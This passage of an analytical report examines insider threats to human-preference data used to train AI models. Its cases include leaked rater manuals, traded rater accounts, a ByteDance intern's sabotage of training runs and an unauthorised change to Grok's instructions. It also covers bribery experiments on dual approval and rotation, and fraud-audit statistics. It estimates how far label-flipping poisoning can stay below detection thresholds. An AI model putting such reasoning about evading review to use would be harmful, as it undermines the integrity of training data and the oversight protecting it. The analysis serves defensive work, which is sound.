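In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. They included 700 prompts for an xAI project and at least seven confidential manuals for contractors on how to deal with weaknesses in Google's chatbot Bard.

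Ticong doesn't report that anybody tampered with a file, but write access to a rater manual could be more useful to a saboteur than hundreds of accounts. If someone added a line saying that longer answers are more helpful, honest raters would follow it, agree with each other and score well on agreement checks. Their work would also pass dual review, because the reviewers would be using the same manual.

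Other spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' private email addresses, some beside labels such as "high quality" or "cheating". One listed people Scale had banned by mistake. An outsider who could edit such a list might clear a contractor who had cheated or get an honest one removed.

Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. This blocks access by outsiders, but it doesn't determine who inside the vendor can change the instructions or whether a second person has to approve the change.

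### The trade in verified accounts

Vendors pay less for the same work in poorer countries, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, followed the resulting trade through Facebook and WhatsApp, where sellers offer identity-verified accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Some account owners keep the account and hire someone else to do the work for a share of the pay.

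The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and as a Romanian account owner. One contact, in a group of about 1,000 members, said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. He began opening one with the reporters' Spanish phone number, and the reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for photo identification. A worker in Kenya said he had been using a Canadian's account for half the earnings. Another man said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

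These claims come from people advertising themselves to strangers. One seller took $100 from the reporters, demanded another $50 and never handed over an account, so some of the offers are scams. Still, the screenshots and the attempted registration make it hard to doubt that some workers use accounts in other people's names.

This is the most serious weakness of separation of duties in the public record, because the rules treat two accounts as separate people even when one person controls both. If one person controlled 40 of the 1,000 accounts in the earlier worked example, random assignment would give that person both the prompt and the rating on about 66 comparisons. If three accounts judged each comparison, the same person would hold at least two of the three votes on about 194. With one account, both numbers would be zero.

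The man with a team suggests a harder problem than one person typing into 40 accounts. His workers would judge ordinary comparisons separately, so their labels wouldn't show the copying that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues looked for. But he could tell them all how to choose whenever a certain subject came up. He would also avoid most of the labour that makes fake accounts hard to run, because his workers would do the ordinary ratings for their own pay.

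Several people can also use a single account. Entry test results, gold-question scores and agreement rates are tied to the account, so a new user inherits them. A vendor that rotates partners every week may believe it is keeping two workers apart when both are using accounts with the same owner.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that some of these measures work, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

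Stronger identity checks can also put workers' privacy at risk. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026), a Norwegian newspaper article, covers a French report in which European workers who train AI models said they often had to give their employers biometric data. The report accuses the companies of taking sensitive information from workers and sharing it with other firms. A face check can tie an account to one person more firmly than a document uploaded at sign-up, but it does not show whether that person is taking instructions from someone else.

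### The intern at ByteDance

The best-documented case of sabotage inside a developer involves training code. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern in August 2024 for interfering with a research team's training runs. It confirmed the dismissal in October, after social media posts claimed damage of up to $10 million. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. He repeatedly denied involvement at the time.

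In October 2026 the former intern, Tian Keyu, partly admitted it in a podcast. People who had worked on the affected projects circulated a document disputing his version, and three of them vouched for the document under their own names. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, presents both accounts. ByteDance had given a third version in its 2024 statements.

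| | ByteDance | The colleagues' document | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | Four months | About five times in ten days |
| Target | One team's research project | An image-generation project, then a larger video-generation project | One other intern's programs |
| Effect | None on commercial projects or large models | Months of debugging, with infrastructure staff drawn in | Harm to that intern's experiments, but not to other people's research |

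All three have a stake in the dispute. ByteDance would not want customers to doubt its models, the colleagues lost months of work, and Tian has just raised nearly $30 million for a new company. The firmest evidence is the court ruling, which Bloomberg saw. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan, and the company's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

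Tian said he had acted because the other intern kept stopping colleagues' programs and the team's leader did nothing. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), another comparison of the versions, highlights his remark that this intern at least had administrator rights and so acted more openly. If Tian is right, two interns on one team could shut down other people's work, one of them with official permission.

According to the colleagues' document, the team spent months suspecting the hardware, the data and their own settings, and Tian attended the debugging meetings. They found the cause by accident on July 30, 2024. While looking into a failing run, they noticed that someone had altered the software that feeds data to the model on one machine. The login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used the machine. A day later the team found a large amount of suspected sabotage code in Tian's personal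 folder.

The records led to a suspect within about a day, but only after someone thought to look at them. Requiring a second engineer to approve changes to the team's main code might not have helped, because the alteration was in the copy on one machine. Preference data have the same weakness, since a developer can guard the stored dataset and still train on an altered copy. Comparing what the machines load with what someone approved would catch both kinds of alteration.

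The document also alleges that Tian gave colleagues an openly available model to test and presented it as his own project's. He had not responded to this allegation when 凤凰网科技 published. If it is true, he was responsible for both training his project's model and setting up its test, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

Disrupting a training run is also much easier to notice than poisoning it. The failed runs gave the team a reason to keep searching, but Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models showed no such symptoms.

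### Other insiders at developers

In June 2026 a Beijing court upheld a prison sentence of five years and ten months for an engineer surnamed Wang. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports that his code ran for 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes of his employer's models and training data to free space for his private work. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls the case the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, and says he must also pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. One person's permissions were apparently enough to delete all of it. Anyone who can delete a dataset can often edit it too, and an edit is harder to notice than a deletion of this size.

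In February 2025, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI said that an employee had changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations, and users noticed the odd answers within hours. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change and had circumvented the existing review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

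In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking hundreds of confidential documents about AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports guilty verdicts on all 14 counts. Ding did not tamper with anything, but several of the poisoning attacks described earlier also require access to confidential material. Someone with read-only access to the data could plan such an attack and have an accomplice make the changes.

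### Has a paid rater ever poisoned preference data?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone at a labelling firm or AI developer deliberately poisoning human feedback. The people behind the labelling scandals wanted money and didn't care what the model learned, and the insiders at developers damaged code, files or instructions. Cheats probably greatly outnumber saboteurs among paid raters, since journalists investigating fraud kept finding that the motive was money.

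The absence of a known case is much weaker evidence that none has occurred. Careful sabotage isn't obvious to readers the way spam is, and a developer that noticed strange behaviour might blame it on ordinary errors in the data. A company that traced the problem to a rater would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. ByteDance publicly confirmed its incident about two months after the dismissal, when the story was already spreading.

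If each successful poisoning has a chance d of becoming public, and k of them have happened, the chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − d)^k.

If d is 5%, ten successful attacks would leave an empty record 60% of the time. The chance of an empty record falls below 5% only with 59 or more successful attacks. Nobody knows the true value of d, and it could be close to zero for a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

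## Experiments on people working under dual approval, rotation and independent audit

Public cases can't show how often a control stops people from misbehaving, because nobody knows how many would have tried without it. Economists have studied this question with laboratory games about bribery, where they can count every corrupt choice, and with a large field experiment on pollution auditors in India. None of the participants rated AI answers, but the experiments test the assumption, used in the earlier arithmetic, that two people who must both approve something decide independently.

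### Two officials with a veto

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend dual approval, which they call the "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich.

In the simplest version, one person plays a firm and another plays an official, although the instructions never mention bribery. The firm has 12 units of money, worth five euro cents each, and can send some of them to the official. The experimenter triples whatever the firm sends. The official can refuse the money. Officials who keep it then decide whether to do the firm a favour, which gives the firm 16 units, costs the official 4, and takes 24 from outsiders. In most sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in two a donation to Doctors without Borders took their place.

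If the firm sends 5 units and gets its favour, the firm and the official each end up 11 units better off. But the official could keep the bribe, withhold the favour and save the 4 units, and the firm would have no way to complain. A corrupt deal therefore needs trust, and the official's main reason to grant the favour is the hope of more bribes. That hope was realistic because participants stayed with the same partners for ten rounds.

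In other sessions, two officials had to agree. Each first chose privately. If their choices differed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If their choices still differed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still had not agreed, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the deal.

Suppose one official would agree with probability pᵢ and the other with probability pⱼ. If they decide independently, both agree with probability

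pᵢ × pⱼ,

which can't be higher than either number alone. The f² figure in the earlier worked example relies on the same multiplication. Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals, so pairs of similar people should have completed about 6%. They completed seven times as many.

| | One official | Two officials, each paid the full bribe | Two officials who split the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
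| Corrupt deals completed | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Average bribe, in units | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Both officials chose the corrupt option at once | – | 24% | 22% |
| Officials disagreed at first | – | 32% | 39% |
| Share of those disagreements that ended in a corrupt deal | – | 73% | 53% |

The third row suggests that if Schikora had applied the veto to officials' private first choices, pairs would have completed about as many corrupt deals as single officials did. The extra corruption seems to have come from disagreements in which the honest official gave way. This estimate is rough, because officials might have chosen differently if they had known their first choice was final.

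Even the two officials' first choices weren't independent, because both had seen the same bribe and they had played the earlier rounds together. About 40% of first choices favoured the deal, so if the choices had been independent, both officials would have favoured it about 16% of the time.

The messages help explain why the honest officials gave way. Schikora divided them into 132 statements. More than half were about how to earn more from the firm, while only 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders. When someone raised the harm, a message favouring the profits followed more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

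Some officials also proposed refusing a small bribe so that the firm would offer more next time, and the pairs' decisions fit that strategy. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units has a 9% chance of leading to a completed deal with two fully paid officials and a 15% chance with one. A bribe of 8 has a 72% chance with two and a 56% chance with one. Schikora concludes that two people are better than one at working out that a steady relationship with the firm pays best.

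Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found a similar result in China and Germany. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were paying bribes or taking them. The only exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups.

Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, suggests several reasons why dual approval can backfire. Two people who work together come to like each other and overlook each other's lapses. Each can also feel less responsible, since the other could have objected. People who feel distrusted may also care less about doing the job well. Lambsdorff accepts two-person rules for bank vaults, large transfers and nuclear weapons, where they prevent one person from acting alone.

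A feedback pipeline could resemble the vault if a lone saboteur has to get a false label past an uninvolved colleague, since the saboteur controls only one of the two approvals. It could resemble the bribery game if an outsider offers money to both the rater and the reviewer, which would put them in the position of Schikora's officials.

Schikora's conditions were unusually favourable to corruption. The officials kept the same partners, could talk, and both profited from agreeing. A fixed cost of 4 units replaced the risk of being caught and punished. In one version the second official also received a full bribe at no extra cost to the firm, which no real briber could arrange. Splitting the bribe instead lowered the success rate only from 47% to 42%. The results also come from just 28 pairs of officials. They are good evidence that a veto can fail, but they don't show that a second reviewer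 generally makes corruption worse.

### Approvers who cannot talk

In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied dual approval to the bribe payers, so two people had to agree to pay a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Repeated play with dual approval therefore doesn't always increase corruption.

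Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that participants could communicate in the two experiments where dual approval backfired, but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. But dual approval also applied to the people paying, so the lack of communication might not explain the difference in results. Horten therefore ran an experiment that varied only communication.

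The 177 participants, mostly students in Passau, played five rounds in groups of one firm and two officials, with new groups each round. The firm could offer each official €2, and the deal went through only if both accepted. In about half of the groups, the officials decided without any contact, and in the rest they could first chat for 30 seconds.

| | No contact | 30 seconds of chat |
|---|---|---|
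| Individual officials who accepted an offered bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Offers that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Offers that both officials refused | 25% | 38% |
| Firms that offered a bribe | 67% | 54% |
| Corrupt deals as a share of all opportunities | 17% | 22% |

When the two officials had no contact, each took the bribe half the time and both took it a quarter of the time, exactly as multiplying the individual rates predicts. The same multiplication had failed in Munich. Chatting barely changed how willing individual officials were to take a bribe, but it raised the correlation between their choices from zero to nearly 0.6. Most messages were short attempts to settle on the same answer, and few mentioned honesty or the harm to society.

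The effect on total corruption is less certain. Firms offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat, which offset much of the increase in acceptance. There were 24 corrupt deals in 145 opportunities without chat and 33 in 150 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is also a student's seminar paper, and no money was at stake in the experiment. Participants received snacks, and Horten represented the harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper for each corrupt deal. Horten also ran no sessions with a single official, so the results don't show how much dual approval without contact would improve on having one person decide. They do show fairly clearly how quickly two people's decisions can stop being independent, even when the two have just met.

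For preference data, this supports having the second rater choose without seeing the first rater's choice or being able to message them. If the two disagree, the platform should send the comparison to a third person instead of asking them to settle it. A reviewer who sees the rater's choice before clicking "accept" already knows what the rater wants, just as each of Schikora's officials knew what the other wanted after their first disagreement.

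Honest raters lose something under this rule, because one may have spotted a mistake that the other missed. A vendor could let them discuss comparisons after both choices are final, and use those discussions to improve the instructions without changing the labels. But the vendor can't stop raters from talking outside the platform.

### A new partner every round

Rotation addresses the other condition that helped Schikora's participants, the long relationship between the person who pays a bribe and the person who should refuse it. Its effect is hard to measure in real offices because organisations often act against bribery after a scandal, when their staff are more careful anyway (Abbink, 1999, *Staff Rotation*). Abbink therefore tested rotation in a laboratory in Bonn, in a study published in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

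In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and the experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision that gave each player 36 talers and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be thrown out and lose all their earnings, so an official who accepted a bribe in all 30 rounds would face a total risk of about 9%.

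When Abbink matched firms and officials at random every round, the average bribe was 1.65 talers, compared with 2.93 for fixed pairs, a drop of 44%. Officials chose the harmful decision in 14% of rounds, compared with 43% for fixed pairs.

With fixed pairs, firms offered an average of 3.4 talers more in the round after a favour than in the round after an honest decision. With reshuffled pairs, the difference was 1.2 talers, and the money usually went to a different official. Officials in reshuffled pairs had less to gain from returning a favour, and they did so less often even after receiving a bribe.

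Participants were anonymous in both versions of Abbink's experiment, so anonymity can't explain the drop. On labelling platforms that replace names with permanent worker numbers, a rater and a reviewer who are repeatedly paired can still build a relationship. To copy Abbink's rotation, the platform would have to draw a new reviewer for each item and hide any identifier that lets either person recognise the other.

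Participants met the same people more often than they had reason to expect, because Abbink divided each session into groups of three firms and three officials and matched people only within their group, without telling them. In a small team of specialists, such as the 20 people in the earlier example, everyone would know how soon they would meet again, so rotation might deter them less. Abbink also didn't measure the drawbacks of rotation, such as having to train people for several jobs and losing their experience with particular cases. These drawbacks are probably small for ordinary comparisons, which most raters can judge, and larger for medical or legal ones.

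In later experiments, rotation consistently changed what officials did, but its effect on the people offering bribes varied. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when the firm was a stranger, and more likely to keep the bribe without doing anything in return. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes. The change among Chinese firms was not statistically significant.

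In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. They found this consistent with a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes.

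A labelling firm that introduces rotation should therefore expect some people to keep trying to bribe reviewers. A safe and easy way for reviewers to report offers would help, because a briber who is refused but not reported can try the next reviewer.

All these experiments broke up the relationship between the person paying and the person taking the money. A platform can do this only when both people work on the platform. The man who told AlgorithmWatch that he managed a team of workers would keep his relationship with them however often the platform changed their partners, since he could pay them outside the platform and check their work by asking for screenshots.

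### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

The strongest evidence on any of these controls comes from real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly emissions audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed certification, which the regulator reviewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The three-year limit forced some rotation, but the factory chose the next auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep finding work.

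Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the team made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover the cost of taking all the required measurements.
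- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited this class of factory themselves, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

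Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

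"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the repeated readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, although the 39% in the first row suggests that some auditors still invented convenient numbers.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

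Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Repeat checks do little if a factory can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. But this evidence is weaker than that for the main result, because the team introduced accuracy pay for everyone in the new system at once.

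Many reviewers of preference data are in a similar position to Gujarat's old auditors, because they work for a vendor that earns more when they approve more. To copy Gujarat's new system, the developer would choose reviewers from an outside pool and assign them to batches at random. It would pay them the same whether they accepted or rejected a comparison, and enough to read both answers properly. A separate group would judge a sample again without knowing the earlier verdicts.

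Repeating 20% of the 42,530 comparisons in the worked example would take about 8,500 judgments and cost roughly $850 to $6,000 at the lower prices quoted earlier. This would quickly expose a vendor that accepts large amounts of random clicking, but it would be much less useful against careful poisoning.

Suppose honest raters agree 62.5% of the time, as before, and someone reverses 5% of the labels. The agreement rate in the repeated sample would fall by 1.25 percentage points, a little over twice the standard error. Only an auditor who knew the honest rate very precisely might notice that. If someone reversed 0.5% of the labels, the rate would fall by about an eighth of a point, which is far too little to detect. The Gujarat auditors were easier to catch because more than a quarter of their readings were false, all in the same direction.

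Accuracy pay, which let auditors earn more by measuring pollution correctly, also works poorly for questions of taste, where a reviewer might earn more by guessing what most people would say. A developer could limit it to clear-cut comparisons, such as whether an answer contains dangerous instructions, and pay a flat fee for the rest.

### Sabotage without a bribe

Participants in these experiments could gain by misbehaving, even if only in hypothetical euros, and the auditors in Gujarat had a business to protect. Someone who corrupts preference data out of political conviction, or to get back at an employer, may not respond to the same controls.

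Rotation worked in Abbink's game because firms and officials couldn't count on each other for future favours. Someone whose goal is to change the model needs no favours in return and will flip a label regardless of who reviews it. Random assignment still limits how often two such people are assigned the same comparison, but there is no reason to expect it to discourage them from trying.

The threat of punishment may also have less effect on raters who act on a conviction. Abbink describes an earlier version of the game in which the 0.3% risk of losing everything significantly reduced bribery, while harm to other participants made virtually no difference to people's behaviour. A rater who wants the money has a lot to lose, but one acting on a conviction may not much mind losing a part-time rating job.

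Dual review may, however, work better against a saboteur motivated by a cause than it did against bribery in Munich. Schikora's honest officials risked losing future bribes whenever they used their veto. A reviewer whom nobody has bribed gains nothing by approving a false label, so messages about future profits would not sway them. The saboteur would have to persuade the reviewer that the worse answer was better. That would be difficult if the worse answer said to boil an egg for an hour, but much easier with two similar answers about a disputed political question, where the saboteur might even believe the argument.

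Researchers could test this without paying anyone to cheat, because payment would turn the experiment back into a bribery game. They could recruit supporters of rival football clubs to compare answers about the two clubs, and tell them to judge only accuracy. Partners would work separately in some pairs and could talk in others, and some people would keep the same partner while others changed. The facts about past matches are on record, so the researchers could count how many false labels got through under each arrangement.

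## What records of workplace fraud show

Unlike the participants in bribery games, real fraudsters risk their jobs and sometimes prison. Investigators' records give some idea of how often fraudsters work together and how much they take under different controls. Almost all of the records concern money, so they are better evidence about how people get around controls than about how to protect preference data.

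### How investigators collect the cases

The largest collection of workplace fraud cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners each described, in an online survey, the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. ACFE received 10,276 responses and used 2,402, from 143 countries and territories. It accepted a case only if the investigation was finished and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone found it.

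These rules favour large, solved cases. About 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years but were allowed to describe only one. Frauds that nobody noticed or that a control prevented are missing.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud goes unnoticed at large US companies. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal in 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of these companies, which suddenly faced new auditors and suspicious investors and journalists. They counted only frauds that had begun before the collapse. Earlier studies suggested that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If so, any extra fraud found among them probably had an undetected counterpart elsewhere. For example, if close scrutiny exposes fraud at 3%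 of companies and ordinary scrutiny at 1%, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of the companies committing fraud. Their best estimate of the share caught under ordinary scrutiny was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

If poisoning came to light that often, the lack of a known case would be reassuring. The chance of ten successful attacks all staying secret would be below 2%, compared with 60% at the 5% detection rate used earlier. But listed companies have their accounts audited every year, and their shareholders tend to sue when the price collapses. Nobody examines preference data as regularly, or has as much to gain from finding something wrong.

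### Frauds with accomplices

About half of ACFE's cases involved more than one culprit.

| Culprits | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Colluders took more money than people working alone, but their schemes did not last longer. Two culprits took about $62,000 each, not much more than one person working alone, while groups of three or more took up to $108,000 each. These comparisons between different cases are rough, but they fit ACFE's suggestion that larger groups can get past controls that would stop one person. The culprits may also have chosen accomplices because there was more to steal.

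Accomplices often came from outside the organisation. Suppliers made up 29% of them and customers 11%, and median losses were higher when the accomplice was a supplier or customer than when it was a fellow employee. Rotating staff wouldn't separate an employee from an outside accomplice.

The survey probably exaggerates how common collusion is, because examiners described their largest cases and collusive frauds tend to be large. A control that works well against individuals would also raise the share of cases that involve groups. Suppose 100 people would steal alone and 50 groups would steal together, and separation of duties stops 80 of the individuals but none of the groups. Fraud falls from 150 cases to 70, but the share involving collusion rises from 33% to 71%. These figures therefore don't show that separation of duties fails half the time.

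The earlier 2020 edition of ACFE's *Report to the Nations* offers some support for this explanation. Examiners named a lack of controls as the main cause of 37% of frauds by one person and 27% of frauds with accomplices. They named people getting around existing controls as the main cause of 16% of frauds by one person and 20% of those with accomplices.

### Losses with and without rotation and review

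In its 2026 survey, ACFE also asked which of 18 controls each organisation had when the fraud happened. Separation of duties was not on the list. The closest controls were job rotation or mandatory vacation, which ACFE counts as one control, and management review, in which managers check accounts, transactions and procedures.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
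|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

The figures for rotation are consistent with Abbink's laboratory results, but the last two rows are a reason to distrust all the figures in the table. A code of conduct is only a document, so it seems unlikely to cut losses as much as surprise audits do. Only 12% of the organisations lacked one, and they were probably lax in other ways. Support programmes might remove a motive for stealing by helping staff who are in debt, but they seem unlikely to cut losses by a third. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses,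 by 37% on average, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the kind of organisation that adopts controls.

Organisations that have one control also tend to have others. Among those with at least 100 employees, 32% used rotation or mandatory vacation and 79% used management review, compared with 8% and 41% of smaller ones. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, because median losses ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across size groups. But ACFE compares one control at a time, so an organisation with both rotation and surprise audits contributes to the apparent success of each.

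Median losses also can't measure prevention. Suppose five frauds cost $10,000, $20,000, $60,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The median is $60,000. If a control prevents the two smallest, the median rises to $200,000, and the control appears to have made things worse. A control that exposes more small frauds lowers the median even if it deters nobody. The figures for duration are somewhat better evidence that rotation and review help people find fraud sooner.

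The evidence on separation of duties itself consists mostly of individual cases. In Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases*, the accountant Tammy Thomas explains how failures to separate duties let two large embezzlements continue for years. Such cases make it plausible that separation would have helped, but they leave out organisations that combined the same duties and suffered no theft.

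### People who get round the controls

Having a control in place is often not enough. Examiners attributed 19% of the 2026 cases mainly to override, meaning that someone bypassed an existing control. They attributed another 33% to a lack of controls and 18% to a lack of management review.

Senior people caused far larger losses. The median loss was $50,000 when the culprit was an ordinary employee, $125,000 for a manager and $475,000 for an owner or executive. This is surely partly because executives handle larger sums, whatever the controls. Executives' frauds also lasted longer, at 23 months compared with 8 for employees. Override of controls was about equally common at all three levels, at 19% or 20%, so a developer can't assume that only its most senior staff will override them.

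In a feedback pipeline, the people best placed to switch off a control are the vendor manager and the developer's engineer.

### Reported weaknesses and later fraud

ACFE's survey covers only organisations that suffered a fraud. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) also covers companies where no fraud came to light. US law requires auditors of larger listed companies to report any "material weakness", a flaw in the controls serious enough to let a significant misstatement into the accounts. The researchers collected about 14,000 auditors' opinions from 2004 to 2007 and searched for frauds that lawsuits or federal enforcement actions revealed within three years of each opinion.

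The study's 2015 draft compares 1,406 pairs of companies. Each pair matched a company that had a reported weakness in its controls with one that had none, based on size, losses, recent mergers and several other characteristics. Fraud later emerged in about 35 of the cases with a weakness (2.49%) and about 13 of those without (0.92%). Weak controls are therefore a useful warning, although most companies with a reported weakness had no known fraud afterwards. Only 36 of the 127 frauds in the full sample followed such a report.

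Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accountants or an ineffective internal audit department, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process or account did not. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the area the auditor had criticised. The researchers did not list poor separation of duties as a company-wide weakness, so they would have placed a company with only that flaw in the group whose weaknesses did not predict fraud.

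This finding isn't strong evidence against separating duties, because more than 90% of the frauds involved the chief executive or chief financial officer, and dividing work among clerks was unlikely to restrain them. The finding applies better to a vendor's management than to its raters. A developer deciding whether to trust a vendor may learn more from the competence and independence of the vendor's auditors than from the vendor's rules for individual tasks.

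Two tests in the draft support the idea that weak controls created opportunities for fraud. First, reported weaknesses predicted frauds already in progress but not frauds that began later. If careless managers were simply more dishonest, the weaknesses should have predicted both. Second, the weakness reports might have attracted investigators, but the lawsuits and enforcement actions mentioned the reports in only three of the 36 cases, and excluding those three didn't change the result.

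Auditors also miss many control weaknesses. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, used confidential inspection data to examine why weaknesses often go unreported until a company has to correct its accounts. One significant reason was that auditors failed to identify which controls they needed to evaluate. Some companies with no reported weakness therefore probably had one, which would make the true difference in fraud rates hard to measure. An auditor of preference data could easily make the same mistake by checking the raters thoroughly but not the filter.

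### How poisoning differs from theft

ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. Someone who took a bribe to flip labels might fit this definition, but someone who did it out of political conviction would not. Motive also affects the warning signs. In ACFE's cases, 39% of culprits lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. A politically motivated saboteur may have no unexplained money to spend, and a vendor rarely sees how its remote contractors live.

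Theft leaves something missing, but account reconciliation, which compares two records of the same money, first exposed only about 5% of the frauds in ACFE's data. Those records are still useful in many other cases, because an investigator who receives a tip can use them to confirm the theft and calculate the loss. A poisoned dataset, by contrast, still has the right number of comparisons, each with a valid label, and an investigator who receives a tip about a rater has no second record to check.

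Many thefts also require continual concealment. A clerk who steals one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's money, and a colleague who takes over for two weeks is likely to notice. This is a large part of the case for mandatory vacations, and ACFE's median loss was $250,000 when the culprit had refused to take any. A flipped label stays in the dataset without further action by the rater, and the person filling in during the rater's holiday has no reason to look at it. ACFE's figures for rotation or mandatory vacation may therefore overstate how much rotation would protect preference data.

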